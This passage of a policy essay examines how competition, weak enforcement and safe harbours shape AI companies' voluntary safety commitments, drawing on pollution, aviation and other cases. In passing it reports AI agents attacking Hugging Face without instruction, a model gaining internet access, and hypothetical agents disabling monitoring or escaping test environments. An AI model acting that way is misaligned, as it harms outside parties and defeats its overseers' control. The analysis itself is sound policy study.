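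Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework would score poorly. But vague wording also makes conditional cooperation harder, because competitors can't tell from it whether a company has kept its word. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it isn't clear who would decide.

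Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Several measured the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, which the researchers warn could let standards fall across the industry.

### Clauses about competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promised that before doing so it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025).

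The reasoning behind the clause is sensible for a single company. If people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, OpenAI's restrictions prevent less harm but still lose it customers. But competitors can reason the same way. Suppose three developers each block 95% of requests for help with a serious cyberattack, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. The first developer lowers its own rate to 80%, which is still far better than 50%, and decides that this adds little risk. The second can now point to two less careful competitors and lower its rate too, and then the third can point to three. Each step may look harmless, but an attacker's chance of getting help rises at all three companies.

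OpenAI appears never to have used the clause, and outsiders would probably know if it had, because it promised to announce any adjustment. The company began rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the new version may change or drop the clause. The clause also matters legally. California requires some developers to follow their own frameworks, and a developer could argue that relaxing a safeguard under such a clause complies with its framework.

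Google DeepMind took a similar but looser position in its February 2025 framework, writing that whether it adopted the framework's safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It listed no conditions like OpenAI's, so a retreat would be harder to notice.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version had a broader exception in a footnote. If a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own and would then press the American government to regulate.

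### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's earlier policy required it to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that policy with a version that dropped the requirement. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

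Anthropic's stated reason for no longer binding itself to safety pauses is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

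Anthropic describes conditional cooperation here, but it was reacting to a forecast. It writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. Firms in the earlier numerical model stop complying after others do, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise before any competitor had forced the choice. This suggests that expectations alone can weaken voluntary commitments.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard it already had. The new policy may still damage other companies' promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

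The new policy still has commitments that depend on competitors, but these can only make Anthropic stricter:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
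| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The promise to match strong competitors will rarely apply, because it requires strong evidence about all of them. If there are four competitors and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting good enough evidence about each, it would have good enough evidence about all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A single careless or secretive company can suspend the promise, and most of the companies that Wang and colleagues scored had published nothing about how they protect their weights.

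A model is "highly capable" in this sense if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. On 10 November 2026 the company announced that it had met that threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not crossed it (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The promise to delay covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so it may soon apply if the company is also clearly ahead.

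Anthropic can still use competitors' conduct to justify going ahead, by arguing that its own models add little to the risk others already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve it. Anthropic must also publish how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. These steps make the argument more awkward to use, but they don't limit what it can justify.

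### Other reasons to weaken a promise

Companies also change their frameworks for reasons other than competition. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them. In October 2024 it doubled the longest time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. In the same update, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive online as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, having concluded that this ability was less dangerous than the company had assumed.

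A company's reasons for weakening a safety commitment are sometimes hard to separate from convenience. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its next level of security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, because few employees could do it and the main danger came from other sources. Eight days later it applied that level of security to a new model for the first time. The revised risk estimate may well be right, but a company that will soon have to meet a standard also has a reason to make it less demanding.

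None of these explanations involves a law that others ignored. Anthropic's complaint about regulation comes closest, but it concerns rules that don't exist or don't work, not rules that companies break. In January 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all failed to publish the training-data summary the EU requires, so that failure can't explain why Anthropic in particular rewrote its policy the next month. Competition explains the change without any spillover from ignored laws.

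### Factories that promised to police themselves

Ignored laws could still weaken voluntary promises in another way, if companies are more likely to keep their promises when someone is checking. The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency under a programme that reduces penalties for firms that find and fix their own breaches. By reporting, they committed to keep policing themselves.

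Short and Toffel then looked at which of these facilities improved their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on firms' willingness to behave well but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

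The role of competitors fits the idea that law-abiding firms need to know that cheats get caught. If this carries over to AI, a regulator that never checks whether developers follow its rules will weaken voluntary safety work, even among developers who respect the regulator. But the factories promised to obey an existing law, while AI developers often promise more than the law requires. The factories also chose whether to make the commitment, so the study can't fully separate the effect of inspection from differences between the factories.

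### Letting outsiders look

AI regulators carry out few inspections, so much of the checking depends on access that developers grant voluntarily. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American government test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the leading companies and the White House settled on a voluntary framework for government review. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the details stayed private. Smaller developers have a reasonable complaint, because outsiders can't read the rules and so can't tell whether competitors follow them.

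On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees them all (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because outside evaluators could establish whether a company keeps its word.

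Anthropic had already committed, without waiting for others, to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its own programme, which began on 16 November with the research groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". When one of Anthropic's responsible practices attracts new recruits, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is conditional cooperation in the opposite direction, with one company's good conduct raising the standard for others. But Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, and OpenAI had other reasons to open up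 after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

A dispute at OpenAI showed how fragile such cooperation can be. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open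 disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about secrets, even for staff who work with evaluators, and outsiders haven't seen the messages. But the effect on cooperation depends on what the remaining employees believe. Someone who isn't sure what they may tell METR, and has just seen colleagues lose their jobs, will probably share less. OpenAI chose METR as one of its embedded evaluators five weeks later, and its published procedures cover talking with employees and settling disputes. Those procedures may help more than any assurance about why the three had to leave.

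### Stricter practice in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each took on a large burden alone, contrary to what conditional cooperation predicts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, announced tighter security and monitoring, citing the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power, Constantin reports. If that means 20 additional chips for every 100 doing useful work, a competitor that skips the monitoring gets a fifth more work from the same number of chips.

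OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Such training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. However, Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, though OpenAI says the team still exists.

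Anthropic met one of its voluntary goals on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause nine months earlier, so weakening the promise didn't prevent the pause. But the announcement came three weeks after the company released Claude Mythos 5.2, when holding back the next model costs less than usual. A pause in general release also leaves a company free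 to keep training models and using them internally.

Fear of a serious accident explains these steps better than improved compliance with any law. The EU began enforcing its rules in the same month that OpenAI introduced its new safeguards, so the threat of fines may have contributed, but OpenAI gave the attack and Astra's abilities as its reasons.

Both companies also want safety rules that bind their competitors. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. OpenAI has proposed that developers show their safeguards work before their AI passes agreed levels of capability, arguing that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of that proposal, notes that it leaves open both the first threshold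 and how a developer would pass the check. Until OpenAI settles both, its competitors can't know what they would be agreeing to or whether others were complying.

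## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Voluntary safety commitments differ from the other seven cases because no government made the rule. But AI companies deciding whether to keep their promises are in much the same position as file sharers or New York employers. They have to guess how many others comply and what happens to those who don't.

| Case | Rough share of violators | Who faced punishment | Lawful alternative | Effect on legitimacy | Effect on cooperation | Effect on safety practice | Strength of evidence |
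|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music file sharing | About one in six American internet users in 2004 | At least 30,000 people sued or threatened, mostly for sharing openly | Poor at first, good once streaming arrived | Students' disapproval of copying fell slightly, cause unclear | Users and programmers moved to tools that were harder to trace | No close equivalent | Moderate |
| Encryption export controls | Unknown; most companies obeyed, many individuals didn't | One well-known programmer investigated, never charged | Weak keys, foreign servers and printed books, then an email notice | Ridicule from activists, otherwise unknown | Companies kept quiet for fear of refusals; large open-source projects later filed notices | Companies left out security features | Good on security, weak on attitudes |
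| Drug prohibition | 8% of Americans aged 12 and over in a month, 46% at some time (2005) | About half a million prisoners; police targeted Black neighbourhoods more heavily | None for most drugs | Distrust of police in some areas, with several causes | Some witnesses to overdoses avoid calling for help | Some states banned drug-testing strips | Moderate on reporting, weak on the ban itself |
| Unlicensed software, model licences and crawler instructions | 37% of PC software in 2017; between 3% and 36% of links between models and projects | Very few | Usually yes | Unmeasured | Websites block obedient crawlers along with the others | Bans on harmful uses get lost | Good on counts, none on spillover |
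| New York's hiring audits | Unknown; 14 of 267 employers had posted an audit | No known fines | Yes, including giving the software less weight | Unmeasured | Two complaints in two years | Employers probably withhold bad audits | Good on missing audits, weak on reasons |
| EU AI Act | Over a third of expected training-data summaries missing | No known fines; more than 30 companies got letters | Yes, the official form | Unmeasured | More companies published once fines were possible | Unclear | Moderate |
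| California's SB 53 | Unknown; one prominent accusation | Nobody under this law; OpenAI under older ones | Yes, including rewording the framework | Too early to tell | OpenAI published reports but allegedly resisted subpoenas | Companies have a reason to write vaguer frameworks | Weak |
| Voluntary commitments | Unknown; companies showed evidence for 53% of the items checked | Nobody, apart from criticism | Yes, withdrawing the promise | Some observers now consider such promises worthless | Some companies admitted outside evaluators | Promises weakened, but some precautions became stricter | Moderate on documents, weak on causes |

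The shares of violators aren't comparable across rows, because some rows count people and others count documents. The effect on legitimacy is the least studied. Researchers have asked students about copyright and Chicago residents about the police, but apparently nobody has asked AI developers whether they think a particular regulator should be obeyed. The patterns below therefore rest mainly on what people and companies did.

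### Four patterns and their exceptions

Some of the least respected rules banned what people were already doing. Americans drank before Prohibition, and students copied music for one another before anyone sued them. Acemoglu and Jackson's model predicts that such bans will run into trouble and explains why tightening rules gradually can work better.

New York's audit law doesn't fit this pattern. It required a new document without banning the software, yet very few employers posted one. The EU's training-data summary was also new, but most of the expected summaries now exist. New York's requirement was easier to avoid because employers could decide for themselves that the law didn't cover them, while the European Commission knew which companies owed a summary.

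The music industry's lawsuits suggest that punishing only a few violators breeds contempt. But fines against a few companies apparently reassured the environmental managers whom Thornton and colleagues interviewed, most of whom thought the penalties were deserved. Under drug prohibition, police punished huge numbers of people, yet some neighbourhoods still deeply distrusted the police. So the number of penalties probably matters less than whether onlookers think the people punished behaved worse than everyone else. Other AI companies will likewise want to know whether OpenAI, which California is suing, behaved worse than the rest of the industry.

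People also disclose less when disclosure brings punishment. Young men who wrote to the government about not registering for the draft risked punishment, as do employers that publish a bad audit. Yet AI companies kept disclosing incidents in 2026. Anthropic reported more in October, after several attorneys general had written to OpenAI and California had subpoenaed it.

One likely reason is that when an incident involves another organisation's computers, the victim can disclose it. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did. If an AI agent disables monitoring inside its own developer's network, no outsider knows. If legal pressure does discourage disclosure, these internal incidents will probably disappear from public reports first, and they may be just as important for safety.

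Authorities sometimes undermine their own rules, as when the American government collected income tax from bootleggers and New York's consumer department refused to look for unreported violations of the audit law. But the Dutch government openly stopped punishing cannabis users while keeping the ban, and in 2005 its citizens used less cannabis than people in several other European countries. The EU announced in advance when fines for general-purpose models would become possible, and more companies published summaries around that date. Leniency may do less harm when the government explains it and people know how long it will last. Two examples are thin support, though, and neither includes data on what people thought of the authorities.

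### A few companies or thousands of publishers

The cases differ most in whether the authorities can find everyone the rule covers. Inspectors could visit every frontier developer. If one of them ignores a rule for a year, the regulator almost certainly knows and has decided not to act, or not to act yet.

People who modify and republish open-weight models are much more like file sharers. If one official could check 20 of the two million descriptive model pages on Hugging Face a day, checking them all would take 100,000 working days. A team of 36, the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit, would need more than 12 years. Software could do much of the sorting, but officials would still have to find the publishers and persuade a court that each one had broken a rule.

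The two groups are also likely to ignore rules in different ways. Small publishers mostly seem not to know or care what the rules require, so a better upload form might help them comply. It would have almost no effect on frontier developers, which know the rules and can hire lawyers to interpret them narrowly. Checking those companies takes inspectors who can see and understand their internal records.

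A developer can move a model from one group to the other by releasing its weights. Rules on open-weight models are therefore most likely to work if they apply before release, when the regulator has only one company to deal with.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Congress hasn't passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, so legislators can still choose how many developers would be violating it on its first day. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and published the text on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause work on the most advanced systems and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. In September, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled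 Congress.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) gives a stricter version of the first test, under which a system must beat humans in most domains or tasks. The difference matters because many people would say that today's best models already match humans on a broad range of tasks.

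The bill also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six listed traits. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

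The pause, by contrast, would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same figure the EU AI Act uses to presume systemic risk. Stan reports that it would start immediately and end once the new department was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the ban on precursor traits would outlaw AI already in use. It cites the sponsors' press release, which said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It concedes that people could argue over whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research.

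This criticism is hard to answer on the bill's wording. Deception is an even broader trait than automated research, since a model that can bluff in a card game can deceive a human.

The sponsors don't seem to have answered it directly. Roll Call reports that Casar spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs and said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. That is true of the pause, which has a computing threshold, but the ban on precursor traits, as Reason describes it, has no such threshold. In a clip on Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he described the target as AI so powerful that people can't control it or turn it off, which is much narrower than the list of traits.

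The sponsors could also reply that the broad wording is deliberate because they mean to stop existing systems. Sanders told reporters it was irresponsible to let companies build more advanced products if their leaders admit they are losing control. But a developer who read the text alongside Casar's remarks would have to guess whether a prosecutor would follow the text or the remarks.

### What a ban that most developers break would risk

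If Congress passed the ban on precursor traits as Reason describes it, every leading developer would probably be breaking the law on the first day. Anyone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model might be too, because the ban covers possession.

The government could easily find the frontier developers and order them all to stop, but that would mean withdrawing products that many people and businesses rely on. If officials weren't willing to do that, they would have to prosecute one company and explain why they had spared the others, or leave the law unenforced, as the Trump administration did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Against people with downloaded copies of models, the law would probably work about as well as copyright law did against file sharers.

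The ban could also discourage safety testing. Developers' safety frameworks already cover several of the listed traits, such as help with weapons and the automation of AI research. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. Under the bill, a similar announcement about an existing model could come close to admitting a violation.

Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, but for testing this may be one of the bill's better features. A company that avoids a test because it fears the result is arguably reckless, so ignorance wouldn't necessarily protect it. Its lawyers would still probably rather defend an untested model than one the company had documented as having a banned trait.

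Business partners would also have less reason to report violations, as in Acemoglu and Jackson's model. A cloud company that funds an AI developer, or runs a banned model itself, wouldn't want to invite investigators.

Employees might be more willing to report violations. Fortune quotes a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking only for himself, in support of the bill. If some employees think a strict law is right, it would have potential informers inside the companies, which the music industry never had among file sharers. But the bill's supporters may not be typical of their colleagues.

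### A narrower ban

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republican support. Reason points out that the September bill uses the term only once and never defines it. The skinny bill would therefore need to define it.

A short bill that banned only the automation of AI research, in the same words, could be broken just as widely as the long one, because that is the trait leading developers most clearly show already. The number of traits a law bans matters less than whether most developers comply when it takes effect.

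For example, Congress could bar developers from letting an AI system design and train its successor unless named people had approved the plan, the start of training and any later change to the goals. Most developers could probably meet that rule now, so they would have a reason to want it enforced against a competitor that broke it. Inspectors could ask to see the approvals. Congress could then tighten the rule in steps as it learned more.

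This has two serious drawbacks. Approval could become a formality if the people approving a plan can't understand it or have only minutes to read it. A limit set just beyond current practice, so that most developers already comply, also leaves in place the current risks, which the sponsors consider intolerable.

For them, a temporary pause has an advantage over the ban on precursor traits because it stops further work without making developers criminals for having built their existing models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary and wants a federal AI agency. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which he wrote on the day of the announcement, before the sponsors published the text, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also praised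 the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

Others propose measuring before banning. A bipartisan House bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) track self-improving AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026). Federal evaluators would know more about how much AI research advanced models can do by themselves, which would help Congress choose a limit that developers haven't already exceeded. However, models might exceed it while NIST was still collecting data.

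### How pilots report their own mistakes

To draw a sensible line, officials need to know what is going wrong, and much of that information comes from the people who made the mistakes. American aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), investigators of a 1974 airline crash found that people in the aviation system weren't sharing information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

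Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which runs the system and, unlike the FAA, has no power to punish them. NASA's staff remove anything that could identify the people involved. They also return the part of the form with the reporter's name without keeping a copy, as the FAA's *AC 00-46E*, an earlier version of the official rules, explains. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone unless they are about accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

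The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. Suppose a pilot flies into restricted airspace by mistake and files a report that week. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it can't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. Rotor & Wing International quotes them from the official rules:

- The violation was inadvertent.
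- It didn't involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the person lacked the necessary competence.
- The FAA hadn't found the person in violation of aviation rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they filed the report within ten days.

Under later versions of the rules, the ten days can run from when the person became aware of the violation or should have. The five-year condition limits abuse. The FAA's finding stays on record even though the penalty doesn't apply, so a pilot who benefits from the waiver once can't count on it again for five years.

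The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. More recently, NASA's safety newsletter *CALLBACK* put the number at over 10,000 a month and the total at more than 2.3 million.

These numbers don't show that flying became safer, and some of the growth must come from heavier air traffic and more kinds of workers filing reports. AOPA says pilots often file to get the waiver, and Shackelford, a law firm, notes that some regard it as a "get out of jail free" card. This self-interest may be why the system has lasted, since a pilot who resents the FAA has the same reason to file as one who respects it.

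The waiver covers only individuals. Airlines and repair stations have a separate disclosure programme that can spare them an enforcement action altogether, according to Shackelford's *Changes to the Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities for Mechanics*. Under the FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020), the agency forgoes enforcement if an organisation detects a violation, discloses it and promptly fixes the cause.

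The FAA instead requires manufacturers to report certain defects, and AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that those who miss the deadline can't expect immunity if they disclose the defect later.

### Safe harbours for AI

Most current American proposals on AI incidents are more about who must report or test than about immunity. In its recommendations, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls on Congress to legislate on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, defines critical safety incidents and "independent verification organizations", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office. In September California's governor ordered faster work on a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. The proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act would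 set up a federal testing programme and fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket.

Researchers and a California legislator have both proposed forms of immunity. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue outside researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Companies' terms of use often forbid the methods testers have to use, so a careful researcher can look like an attacker. This safe harbour would protect testers, whereas an early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have helped developers. It would have made it easier for a company to defend itself in injury lawsuits if an independent body had certified its model.

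The main objection to such protection is that it shelters negligence. This is a strong objection to SB 813, because injured people would have borne part of the losses from a certifier's mistake. It also applies to aviation, where a careless pilot can escape a suspension because carelessness is usually inadvertent. The FAA accepts this in order to learn about mistakes it would otherwise never hear of, but it excludes accidents, crimes and incompetence from the protection.

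The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how those exclusions might work for AI. Nobody seems to have told the agents to attack, so the violation might count as inadvertent, though California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, but it had noticed something irregular in May, so a regulator could argue that the ten days had run out long before. The attack also harmed another company, which makes it closer to an accident than a near miss. A safe harbour modelled on aviation would therefore probably not have protected OpenAI. It might have protected a company that reported that its agents had escaped a test environment before they reached anyone else.

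Anonymity would be harder to arrange. Removing the name from a report on a frontier model hides little when only a few companies could have built it. Anonymity would better protect employees from retaliation, as long as their reports left out details that would let a manager identify them. They could send the reports to a body with no power to punish, as pilots do, but the regulator would still need another way to get the technical details.

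The cost of immunity also depends on what it covers. In the earlier invented example, disclosing an incident cost $10 million, and silence was cheaper unless exposure would cost more than $50 million. If a safe harbour removed $6 million of official penalties and legal costs, that threshold would fall to $20 million. Blocking victims' claims would remove another $2 million and lower the threshold to $10 million, but the victims would bear that cost.

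A promise from California alone would have the same weakness as the record industry's Clean Slate amnesty, because it wouldn't bind the European Commission or other states' attorneys general. Those authorities could agree not to use a report as evidence and still investigate the incident from other sources, much as the FAA can record a violation it discovers independently.
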